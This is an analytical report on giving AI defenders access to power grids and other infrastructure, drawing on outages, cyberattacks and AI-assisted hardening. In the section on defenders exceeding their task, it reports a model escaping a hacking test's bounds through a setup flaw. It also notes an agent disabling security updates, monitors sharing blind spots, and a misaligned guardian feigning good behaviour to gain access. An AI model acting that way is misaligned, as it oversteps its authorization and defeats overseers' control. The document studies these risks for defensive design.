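Chemical plants and refineries have kept protection separate from control for decades. The control system might adjust valves continuously to hold the pressure in a vessel near its target. A separate safety instrumented system, with its own pressure sensors, logic and shutoff valve, shuts the process down if the pressure passes a limit and otherwise does nothing.

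International standards grade these systems by how often they fail when needed. A system at safety integrity level 1 may fail, on average, in at most one in ten emergencies. The limit is one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Many systems use three sensors and act when two agree, so one broken sensor cannot cause a shutdown or prevent one.

Part of the case for separation is that it makes the control system and the safety system less likely to fail together. Suppose the control system fails to control the pressure once every ten years, and a level 3 safety system fails in one of 1,000 such events. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together about once in 10,000 years. But if just 1% of the control failures came from a fault that also disabled the safety system, such as a broken sensor that both relied on, they would fail together about once in 900 years.

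A monitor that limits a guardian AI will tend to fail when the AI does if the two share a computer, sensors or software. CISA recommends keeping safety systems on a separate part of the network from control systems, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the other. CISA also notes that if operators detect an intrusion on the safety network, shutting the plant down can turn a danger to people into a financial loss. Such an intrusion happened in 2017, when the Triton malware reached a safety system at a petrochemical plant.

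Safety instrumented systems are a better precedent for the devices around an AI than for the AI itself. They are trusted because they are simple enough to test and do very little. They also usually stop the process if they lose power, for example because a spring closes the valve. By the four measures of embedding, such a system can change very little, but service stops without it. That is acceptable at a refinery, where a shutdown is expensive but safe, but not at a substation.

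### How the designs compare

The table adds a watch-only guardian and one with full access at either end.

| Design | What enters the plant from the AI | What limits the AI | If the AI vanishes | If it errs or someone hijacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-only | Nothing | One-way link | Its alarms stop | False or missing alarms |
| Adviser | Nothing directly | Operators approve its proposals | Operators work without advice | Operators may follow bad advice |
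| Veto | Requests to hold listed commands | Fixed list, time limit, key switch | Listed commands pass unexamined | Needed commands wait, or bad ones pass |
| Link switch | A signal to disconnect | Few switches, automatic reconnection | Links stay up | Sites lose remote control for a time |
| Expiring access | Any command in scope while access is open | Operators open it and a clock closes it | Operators do the work | Damage within the scope, which may last |
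| Simplex | Continuous commands | A monitor and a verified simple controller | The simple controller takes over | Bad service or wear within the limits |
| Full access | Any command at any time | The AI's own goals | Operators lose whatever they relied on it for | Anything the equipment can do |

Official advice currently favors the designs at the top of the table. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this advice rules out giving an agent even a veto at a substation. Yet the same agencies recommend human approval and temporary credentials for high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organizations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks. The December 2025 advice is more permissive at the bottom of the hierarchy, where, according to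 CISA and ASD's ACSC, some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads.

Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the May guidance was the first from these five countries to deal specifically with AI agents, and that it is not legally binding but may influence what regulators expect.

The advice also rests mainly on the weaknesses of today's AI, such as inventing facts and following instructions hidden in its input. A much more capable AI might have fewer of these weaknesses and so make fewer mistakes. Limits on its powers would still matter if its goals were wrong, because a more capable AI would then do more harm. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a small example of an agent that is assigned to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

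### Trials on the power grid

The best-known attempt to build an AI defender for part of the grid is probably DerGuard, led by Zonouz at Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech's *Department of Energy Awards $4.2 Million to Guard Power Grid* announced the project in March 2024. Its aim was an AI that automatically finds and stops threats to distributed energy resources, which are small sources and stores of power such as rooftop solar panels and batteries, along with controllable car chargers. The researchers planned to start by identifying the sets of devices whose compromise would harm the grid most, so that engineers could examine and patch those first.

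Two years later, the work was still in the laboratory. *Securing the Grid's Edge* (Smith, 2026) describes the part done at the University of Illinois, where researchers test known ways of attacking inverters, the devices that convert a solar panel's output into grid power. They use controllers whose logic resembles an inverter's, and real utility equipment with no live power running through it. The first phase was due to end in September 2026 but could be extended by 12 months if the Energy Department agreed. Smith gives no figures on how many attacks the AI finds or stops, so the project has so far produced more evidence about how to attack inverters than about how well an AI can defend them.

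Sandia Lab News' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* reports on a neural network that detects physical faults, cyberattacks and combinations of the two. It can run on an inexpensive single-board computer, so a utility could install a defender that only watches at many small sites.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020) went much further toward autonomy. It describes software trained to adjust the settings of solar inverters when an attack makes the grid's voltage oscillate. The software runs locally and uses only local measurements. A little like a protective relay, it counters the oscillation without trying to detect the intruder. Each copy can change only the inverters it serves, but nobody approves its actions.

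Zonouz describes AI as "both a shield and a target for the grid" and wants the grid to keep operating safely when its AI fails or an attacker compromises it. A defender can meet that standard only if its limits apply to the whole grid as well as to each device.

### When small powers add up

Several narrow powers can combine into a broad one. Suppose the utility gives one AI both the link switch and a veto over commands to close breakers. Neither power alone lets it cut anyone's electricity. But after a storm trips feeder A, a hijacked AI could disconnect the control center and block the automatic recloser's command to close the breaker, leaving customers on that feeder without electricity until a technician arrived. The utility might have missed this risk if it reviewed each power separately. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dividing such roles among separate agents, such as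 one that only reads and another that only acts. This helps if the agents fail independently, which is doubtful when they are copies of the same model.

Powers also grow over time. In another of the directorate's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to avoid delays and reviews its permissions only once. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool then gains all of the agent's access, and the payments that follow look legitimate in the records. A grid operator could end up in the same position without ever deciding to, if it exempted one more action from approval after each successful year. If every permission expired unless someone renewed it, the operator would at least have to decide whether to keep each one.

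The clearest measurements concern many devices that each have a little power. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) reports an internet search that found more than 66,000 solar devices outsiders could reach. At least 11,826 appeared to run software with known weaknesses. On the Hawaiian island of Oahu, the researchers confirmed 571 devices with serious exposures, such as control pages that require no password. Together these could produce 41.1 megawatts, less than 4% of peak demand in the model of the island's grid used in the study.

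Raymaker and colleagues then calculated the worst that someone controlling all 571 devices could do. Such an attacker could push the voltage below the accepted minimum, 90% of normal, at any of the model's 37 buses. At 18 of them, it could fall below 80%, low enough to damage motors. Six of the 89 transmission lines could carry more than their rated current. The worst outcomes can't all happen at once, because each needs a different combination of settings. A real attacker also might not be able to control every device at the same time.

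These numbers are for an attacker, but a hijacked guardian with authority over the same inverters could do the same physical damage. Limits on individual devices can fail to prevent it. Every inverter in the calculation stays within its rated capacity, so a separate Simplex monitor on each one, checking only that rating, would have detected no violation while the island's voltage collapsed.

Better local rules would catch some of this. An inverter can measure the voltage at its own terminals, which reflects what the other devices are doing, so a rule could return it to standard settings when that voltage drops too far. But the inverter can't measure the current in a transmission line on the other side of the island.

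The alternative is to limit the total capacity that the defender can control. Raymaker and colleagues repeated the calculation for attackers who control only some of the capacity, varying the share in steps of ten percentage points. Low voltage first appeared at 40%. At 30%, the attacker could still overload four lines, so a limit that prevents one kind of harm can be too high to prevent another.

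A utility could build the limit on total changes into the devices instead of relying on a central counter, which would be one more system for an attacker to seize. Suppose it divided the inverters into five groups of equal capacity, each spread evenly over the island, and each group accepted changes from the guardian only on its own weekday. No more than 20% of the capacity, or about 8 megawatts, could then change in a day. The changes would also have to expire after 24 hours, because otherwise a hijacked guardian's changes could accumulate across all five groups by Friday.

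That scheme would severely limit the guardian in an emergency. If malware took over inverters in all five groups on a Monday, the guardian could repair only one group that day. Operators could open emergency access to the rest, but all 41.1 megawatts would be exposed while that access stayed open. A utility has to choose between a fast response everywhere and a limit on how much harm the guardian can do quickly, unless simple devices at each site can handle the urgent part of the response.

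Where to set the total also depends on who might control the guardian. An ordinary intruder would be unlikely to find the most damaging combination of 571 settings, so a generous limit might be good enough. Raymaker and colleagues found it with an optimization program, and a superintelligent guardian with bad goals presumably could too. Their calculation also covers only steady conditions, so it leaves out attacks that switch inverters back and forth in time with the grid's own oscillations. A limit that looks safe in their model could still be too high against an opponent capable of such an attack.

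## How a defender's own failure spreads to what it protects

A defender can harm the system it protects if it keeps running but does the wrong thing, if it stops working when something depends on it, or if an attacker takes it over. NATO's AICA researchers admitted that their agent might break the computer it was meant to protect, but no AI defender has yet run a grid long enough to show how often that would happen. Ordinary security software has a longer record, and its worst failures have detailed public explanations.

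### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, looks for signs of attack on a computer and blocks whatever seems malicious. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that running there lets Falcon observe every program that starts and every file that changes, block an attack midway, and load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do.

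New kinds of attack appear too quickly for CrowdStrike to release new software each time, so it also sends out small files that describe suspicious behavior. These files contain settings, not code. One of them crashed computers around the world in July 2024, through the following steps:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike gave Falcon a new way to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the code supplied only 20.
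2. The test files had a wildcard in the 21st position, meaning that anything would match, so Falcon never looked for the missing piece. The first files that customers received had the same wildcard.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a specific value in the 21st position. The program that checks new files approved it, because that program also assumed there would be 21 pieces.
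4. The next time Windows notified Falcon of a message between programs, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, and the computer crashed.

If an ordinary program makes this mistake, usually only that program crashes, because Windows confines it to its own memory. Code in the kernel isn't isolated from the rest of the kernel in this way, so when it makes the same mistake, Windows halts the whole computer.

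Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't received it. Many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. By July 29, ten days after the crash, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, Linux and macOS machines don't use this file and weren't affected.

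If a defender shares a component with the system it protects, it can do damage by crashing even when the system would run without it. A Windows computer, for example, keeps running if someone uninstalls Falcon. Falcon therefore looks harmless by the fourth measure of embedding, which is whether service stops without the defender. Anyone who applies that measure also has to ask what happens when the defender crashes, not only what happens when it is missing.

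Falcon also didn't issue a wrong command, mistake a good program for malware, or delete anything. A fixed list of permitted actions or a time limit on its access wouldn't have prevented the outage, because those controls restrict a defender's deliberate actions.

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare filters and speeds up traffic between websites and their visitors. Each request to a customer's website goes through Cloudflare's proxy, a program that runs security checks before forwarding the request. One check uses a machine learning model to score how likely the request is to have come from a bot. Every few minutes, Cloudflare sends its servers a new file listing the traits the model should use.

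On November 18, 2025, a change to a database's permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. According to Cloudflare's (2025) post-mortem, published the same day, the software could handle at most 200 traits. It normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy at the time. The newer one crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots also blocked real people. Websites on the older version that didn't block visitors based on the scores were unaffected.

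Engineers needed about three hours to get most traffic flowing again. At first the database sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing, and the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's own security products made the outage worse. Customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare bot-screening tool that was down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that security systems kept staff from reaching repair tools. A utility could face the same problem if its guardian AI checked the identity of every operator who logged in, because if the AI crashed, the people who could restart it would be locked out.

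The second outage came on December 5, while engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, popular software for building websites. They gradually released their main change, which let Cloudflare inspect larger messages. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger messages, so they turned it off using a system that reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) explains that turning off the tool exposed a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

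This time the newer proxy kept working. Having two versions limited the damage on both days, even though neither was reliably the safer one.

### What the companies have changed

CrowdStrike added the missing checks and now releases these files in stages, starting with a small group of machines. Customers can also choose when and where to accept them.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a similar but broader program, finished in April 2026. Most internal configuration changes now roll out gradually, and software reverses them if it detects trouble. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If it has none, it either lets traffic through unchecked or stops it, whichever Cloudflare judged less harmful for that service; for the bot check, it lets traffic through. Cloudflare also built backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practiced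 using them in a drill.

Staging updates delays urgent fixes. Suppose a guardian AI protects 10,000 substations and sends each update to 1% of them, expands to 10% after an hour, and reaches the rest an hour later. A fault that shows immediately would hit 100 substations instead of 10,000. But 9,000 would wait two hours for an urgent fix, and in Booz Allen's laboratory test, AI attackers reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Cloudflare considers near-instant changes useful but rarely necessary. A guardian facing a much faster opponent may need them more often.

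Microsoft has worked on the shared component instead. It announced a private test of its new approach in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), and made the finished version generally available for Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that Windows now reports activity to security products that run outside the kernel, like ordinary programs, and lets those products block it. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup, Windows has ways to recover.

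A defender moved out of the kernel can therefore keep much of its power to read and block without being able to crash the whole computer through a memory error. It could still block the wrong file, since the move doesn't make its decisions more accurate.

The move is only beginning. Bitdefender and Sophos plan their first products for late 2026, and CrowdStrike plans Falcon's for early 2027. CrowdStrike says the new platform will "augment" its kernel protection, which suggests that it intends to keep some software in the kernel. One reason to do so is that an ordinary program may be easier for malware to disable. AICA's designers had much the same concern, but they wanted their agent outside the operating system, behind a hardware barrier that protects it from malware without making it part of the kernel.

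### When an attacker takes over the defender

Staged updates are good at catching faults that cause immediate crashes. They are much worse at catching malicious code that waits.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors an organization's computer network. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion's official updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as genuine, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the hackers. They then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The campaign became public in December, after the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

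Orion kept working normally, so a staged release probably wouldn't have caught the hackers' code. Customers had also given Orion broad access to their networks, which the hackers could use as a starting point.

But the hackers needed a way to send instructions in. If an Orion server had no internet connection, they couldn't use the malicious code on it. The same reasoning favors the watch-only guardian, because hackers who took it over couldn't send commands back through its one-way link.

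Attackers can also exploit a flaw in the defender itself. *A critical Windows 11 and Windows 10 flaw turns Microsoft Defender into…* (Okemwa, 2026) describes how RoguePlanet, a flaw in Windows' built-in antivirus program, gave hackers full control of the computer. An attacker gains more from such a flaw when the defender has more privileges.

In the 2017 Triton attack, the captured defender had very few powers. Attackers got into the safety instrumented system, which handles emergency shutdowns, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware could reprogram the system's controllers. A physical key switch could have prevented this, but staff had left it in the position that permits changes. During the attack, the controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down.

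Someone who controls a safety system like this can cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one. Neither destroys the plant directly. The danger is that an attacker will disable the safety system and also use the ordinary controls to push the process past its limits. Independent faults would rarely affect both systems together, but an attacker can make both fail at the same time.

### The Iberian blackout

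On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in about 90 seconds. Investigators didn't attribute the blackout to an attack. Many of the events in those 90 seconds were protective devices disconnecting equipment, and each device controlled only a small part of the grid.

The cause was high voltage. Alternating-current grids carry some "reactive power", which moves back and forth without doing useful work. Generators that absorb it help keep the voltage down. When one of these generators disconnects, the voltage rises and may push another generator past its limit.

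Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the final report by an expert panel of European grid operators and regulators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
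| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

More than 50 million people lost electricity, some of them for up to 16 hours.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, shows that many weaknesses, including badly chosen protection settings, combined to cause the blackout. Some generators disconnected below the voltage that the rules required them to tolerate, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections broke the rules. Even correct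 settings left little room, because Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

The evidence about individual devices is incomplete. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that overvoltage protection explains some of the last group of disconnections, but that the panel couldn't determine the cause of most.

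This blackout is evidence against trusting simple local devices too much, though they have so far looked like the safe alternative to a powerful guardian. A relay can measure the voltage at its own plant, but it can't calculate how disconnecting that plant will affect others. The devices didn't need common software to fail together, because they all responded to the same rising voltage. The model of Oahu's solar inverters had shown how the small effects of many devices could combine to damage a grid, and in Spain such effects combined without anyone directing the devices.

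Some of the missing protection was also too slow to switch on. Spain's grid has shunt reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Operators switched them by hand. Only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends switching them automatically, and its simulations show that larger reserves of this kind could have prevented the cascade.

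A guardian AI with authority over the reactors might have acted in time, but a simple voltage-triggered switch on each reactor might have too. Engineers would have to coordinate the switches so that they didn't all act at once and drive the voltage too low. A guardian with a view of the whole grid could help them plan this well before an emergency.

The grid's emergency plan activated and worked as designed, but it couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage. The plan automatically disconnects customers when there is too little generation, which normally shows up as a falling frequency. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because lightly loaded lines tend to run at higher voltages.

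### AI defenders that exceed their task

An AI defender could fail in any of these ways. It could also find a way to do its job that its owners never approved.

OpenAI published an early example in 2024, from a hacking test of its o1-preview model. The computer that the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a setup mistake gave it access to the software running the test. It used that access to start a new copy of the target with a command that revealed the answer, so it solved the assigned problem by controlling a system outside the exercise. OpenAI's July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also showed that a model can go beyond its authorized task.

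These cases show that the problem is real, but they don't show how often a defender at a substation would cause it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, officials and other experts. It lists studying how an AI might attack the computers it runs on as the fifth most cost-effective priority. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security tests or monitoring. The ranking measures what experts think deserves attention and doesn't estimate the chance of an attack.

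In a guardian, this kind of failure would combine the first and third ways. The guardian would use its access as an intruder would, looking for routes that its designers forgot to close, even though nobody had hacked it. A fault like CrowdStrike's affects only the machines that receive the bad file, but an AI that works around obstacles might reach systems that nobody meant to connect to it.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

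One response is to have several AIs check each other, but this helps less than it seems to if they all come from the same underlying model.

Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, studied the problem mathematically for groups of AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They conclude that agents built on one model share a risk that adding more agents cannot remove. They find the same for detection, where monitors with a common weakness have a minimum failure rate however many there are.

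A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a fraction *c* of attacks falls into a blind spot of the underlying model, so every monitor misses them. Each of *n* monitors misses any other attack with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them miss an attack is then

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

Adding monitors shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the shared blind spot, *c*, unchanged. If *c* is 2% and *q* is 10%, one monitor misses 11.8% of attacks. The last column of the table shows monitors that are individually just as good but fail independently.

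| Number of monitors | All miss, same model | All miss, fully independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.002% |

A second monitor is still worth having here, even if it is a copy, but copies added after the third monitor help almost not at all. The comparison also depends on attacks arriving at random. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can use it every time, and then every monitor misses every attack.

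Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are also illustrative, and their result comes from a mathematical model, not a test of real monitors. They also argue that irreversible harm can be prevented only by measures taken beforehand, not by monitoring. This assumes that no review can intercept the irreversible action. A small guard that checks a command before it reaches a breaker does intercept it, so their argument applies to monitors that raise an alarm afterward.

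In a common-mode failure, one fault disables many separate systems through a component they share. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that AI adds new shared components, including training data, model updates and the documents that an AI consults. In their invented example, an attacker tampers with one of these sources, and a grid operator's AI assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine. If many utilities bought the same assistant, it could cause trouble at all of them in the same week by giving them the same bad advice, even if it couldn't send any commands itself.

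### Which kinds of embedding spread the failures

The six incidents had different causes, but a few features determined how far each one spread.

| Incident | Was the defender in the path? | Did one change reach everyone at once? | Was there a quick way around it? | What did the failing parts share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | For some operations, but this didn't cause the crash | Yes | No, technicians repaired many machines by hand | The Windows kernel and one file |
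| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Only for some services, after more than an hour | One bot-detection file |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Yes | Yes, within seconds | No, engineers had to undo the change | An old bug in one version of the proxy |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No | No, customers updated over months | Yes, disconnecting Orion, once someone knew | A trusted source of updates |
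| Triton, 2017 | It could stop the process | No, the attack hit one plant | No, the plant shut down | A network that attackers could reach |
| Iberia, 2025 | Each device could disconnect its own equipment | No | No | The grid's voltage |

The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages spread because a single change reached many machines almost at once, and those machines couldn't keep working when the defender failed. Broad read access didn't spread any of the outages, though it did matter in the SolarWinds case, where the hackers were after information. The power to issue commands also played a smaller part than the dilemma about access suggests, because apart from the websites that turned away real visitors, the outages came from crashes and errors rather than from a defender choosing the wrong action.

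The third premise of the dilemma, that access lets a guardian's failure reach the system, is therefore too simple. If a guardian ran on separate hardware and the plant fell back to ordinary automation, a crash could be fairly safe even if the guardian had extensive access. A guardian with hardly any access could still be dangerous if every substation in the country loaded its files on the same morning.

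The table can't show whether these defenders did more harm than good, because it lists famous failures and leaves out every attack that Falcon or Cloudflare stopped. It is better evidence of how failures spread than of how common they are.

### Would a superintelligent guardian fail like this?

Someone who hopes for a superintelligent guardian could reply that none of this is relevant, because a superintelligence would not miscount a list as CrowdStrike's engineers did. They could add that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals were good for people, would never turn its access against them.

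This is partly right. We can infer almost nothing about a superintelligence's failure rate from that of today's security software. The bugs behind these outages were simple, and Cloudflare already uses AI to check its engineers' code for the kinds of mistakes that caused both its outages. A superintelligent guardian could probably have predicted the cascade in Spain from the relay settings.

But a failure rate is only one part of the risk. Nagaraj and Lee break down the expected harm from an AI agent as

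expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

A more intelligent guardian should fail less often, but the number of systems each failure reaches depends mainly on how people connect the guardian to them. Better judgment therefore doesn't automatically make up for wider access. In a hypothetical case, if a superintelligent guardian failed 100 times less often than today's software, but each failure reached 1,000 times as many systems with the same severity, the expected harm would be ten times greater.

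Some failures also begin outside the guardian's reasoning. According to CrowdStrike, the faulty file had nothing to do with Falcon's AI models. A superintelligence would still need chips, power and data cables, and an attacker could damage any of these. It could plan for such faults, and would presumably do so by staging its updates, keeping backups on different hardware and making sure the grid could run without it. A wise guardian might therefore ask for the safeguards that the objection treats as unnecessary.

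The objection is strongest when safeguards cause delays. A guardian fighting a hostile superintelligence might have good reason to update every substation at once, and it could lose the fight if a rule made it wait two hours. An aligned superintelligence might judge that risk better than the engineers who wrote the rule.

However, its owners would have to know that it was aligned before they let it skip the wait. Months of good behavior wouldn't prove it, since Orion also behaved normally for months while it carried the hackers' code. A guardian with bad goals would have a similar reason to behave well, at least until it had enough access that nobody could stop it.

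## Protecting infrastructure without a resident defender

An AI defender that crashes, is hijacked or has bad goals is most dangerous when it stays connected to live equipment. An AI could instead strengthen a system without being connected to it. It would search copies of the system for flaws, propose repairs and prove some of the software correct, and people would install the results. This possibility casts doubt on the dilemma's first premise, that some attacks will succeed unless a guardian AI stops them. If engineers remove enough weaknesses beforehand, or limit the harm an intruder can do, a guardian may have little left to prevent.

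### Working on copies

Such an AI scores close to zero on the four measures of embedding. It reads source code, settings and a replica of the network, and it can change only the replica. Live commands don't pass through it, and service doesn't depend on it. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists a problem with AI inside a plant that this AI avoids: its model of the process can drift over time. The AI can still affect the plant through the repairs that people install. The SolarWinds hackers reached their targets in a similar way, through software updates that customers installed, so someone other than the AI has to review each repair.

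Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tried part of this in summer 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how Claude recreated cyberattacks against a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. That speed lets defenders change something, rerun the same attack and see whether the change worked. In one run, a tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed and Claude switched to a different known technique, which is welcome resourcefulness in a simulation but would be alarming in a real plant.

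The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on its own cloud platform and fixed what they found. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which used a staging copy with no real data. The models played an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access. The staff tried three methods:

- A model read the source code and reported flaws.
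- A model attacked the copy by itself.
- A security researcher directed a model and approved each action.

Reading the code took the least preparation but the most human time, because it produced the most exaggerated reports and experienced engineers had to sort through them. The other two methods both found a flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in computing costs.

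In this case, removing the flaw was a better defense than AISI's alarms. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous activity, although a more advanced one caught some of it.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A cloud platform's owners can repair it within days, but fixing a flaw in a protective relay takes many more steps. Someone must confirm the flaw, write a patch and persuade the software's maintainers to accept it. The relay's manufacturer then has to build the patch into new firmware, which the utility has to test and install before the substation is any safer.

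OpenAI's Daybreak program, which gives vetted defenders access to its models, has published figures for the early steps. OpenAI wrote in its June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026), that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them, and that vulnerability reports alone "do not protect anyone". The program's main page, also titled *Daybreak*, lists 1,885 issues across 65 open-source projects. These led to 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458, or about one for every four issues. Some of the remaining issues may be harmless, since OpenAI counts findings that people have yet to validate.

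| Work | Flaws found | Repairs | Repairs in live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak, 65 open-source projects | 1,885 issues | 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458 | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Codex Security, over 30,000 codebases | Total not stated | People marked over 70,000 findings as fixed; software judged over 500,000 fixed | Not stated |
| OpenAI's help for US water systems | Not stated | Teams developed patches and confirmed fixes | Some, number not stated |
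| AISI's cloud platform | Several real flaws | AISI fixed them | Yes |
| Claude on a simulated water plant | Not stated | Not stated | None, since the plant was a simulation |

An accepted patch can even help attackers for a while, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of open-source code to find the flaw. If a utility updates its relays once a year, it will install a patch released at a random time six months later on average, and the relays stay exposed until then.

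The work on US water systems comes closest to repairs in the field. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company offered up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help, after recent attacks on those systems. Teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed the fixes without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidized access, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Water and electricity operators are among its priorities.

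The company has also been courting electric utilities. Mak (2026), in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, reports a series of meetings that began in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief executive met with companies such as Duke Energy and Exelon. Another meeting drew utilities that serve more than half of the US population. This attendance shows that utilities are interested, but not that any substations have been repaired. OpenAI also has a product to sell, and it held the talks amid revelations about its own models' part in a cyberattack.

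A lack of money may slow the repairs. Utilities often need regulators' permission to recover costs from customers, and an OpenAI official told Mak that utilities can't simply decide to spend heavily on technology as big banks can. Subsidized access makes the search cheaper, but someone still has to pay the crews who test and install new firmware.

In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Energy Department officials say AI is similarly helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the department's Genesis Mission also funds tools that help manage the grid and support operators in real time. The department therefore hasn't committed to using only AI that leaves once its work is done.

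### Proving software correct

A search for flaws can't show that none remain, no matter how many it finds. Formal verification can rule out a chosen kind of flaw by proving mathematically that a program obeys a written specification for every possible input.

The guard on the hospital's two feeders is small enough to show how this works. Let *a* be 1 when breaker A is closed and 0 when it is open, and define *b* the same way for breaker B. Leaving relay trips aside, the guard must keep

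*a* + *b* ≥ 1

The condition holds at the start, when both breakers are closed, and no single command can break it. The guard lets someone open A only when *b* is 1, and opening A doesn't change *b*. The same reasoning applies to opening B, and closing a breaker never lowers the sum. The condition therefore holds after any number of commands in any order, which no amount of testing could prove.

An attempt to prove that Falcon never reads past the end of a list could have exposed the bug behind the CrowdStrike outage.

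Proofs about real software have taken a lot of work. In 2009, an Australian team finished one for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce that work, and the utility wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a small, separate program checks every step. If that checker is sound, it rejects any false proof, even one written by an AI with bad goals.

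It could still prove the wrong thing, so people have to judge the specification, just as they have to judge the rules for a veto. The proof also holds only if the hardware works as described, and it doesn't protect against a stolen password if the specification allows anyone with that password to change a relay's settings.

### Making the worst outcome physically impossible

Engineers can also accept that attackers will sometimes control the software, and limit what it can do. Idaho National Laboratory, which researches nuclear energy and infrastructure security for the US government, has advocated this for more than a decade. Steffenson makes the laboratory's case in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, arguing that defenders have spent 30 years catching up with each new kind of attack, and that this works only while the gap stays small enough to close.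 Steffenson doubts the gap will stay that small, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser.

The laboratory's methods are called cyber-informed engineering and consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out exactly how the system performs them, and change the system so that a digital attack can't cause the most catastrophic failures. The aim is to limit the damage from any attack, however clever. Steffenson doesn't want utilities to disconnect everything to achieve this.

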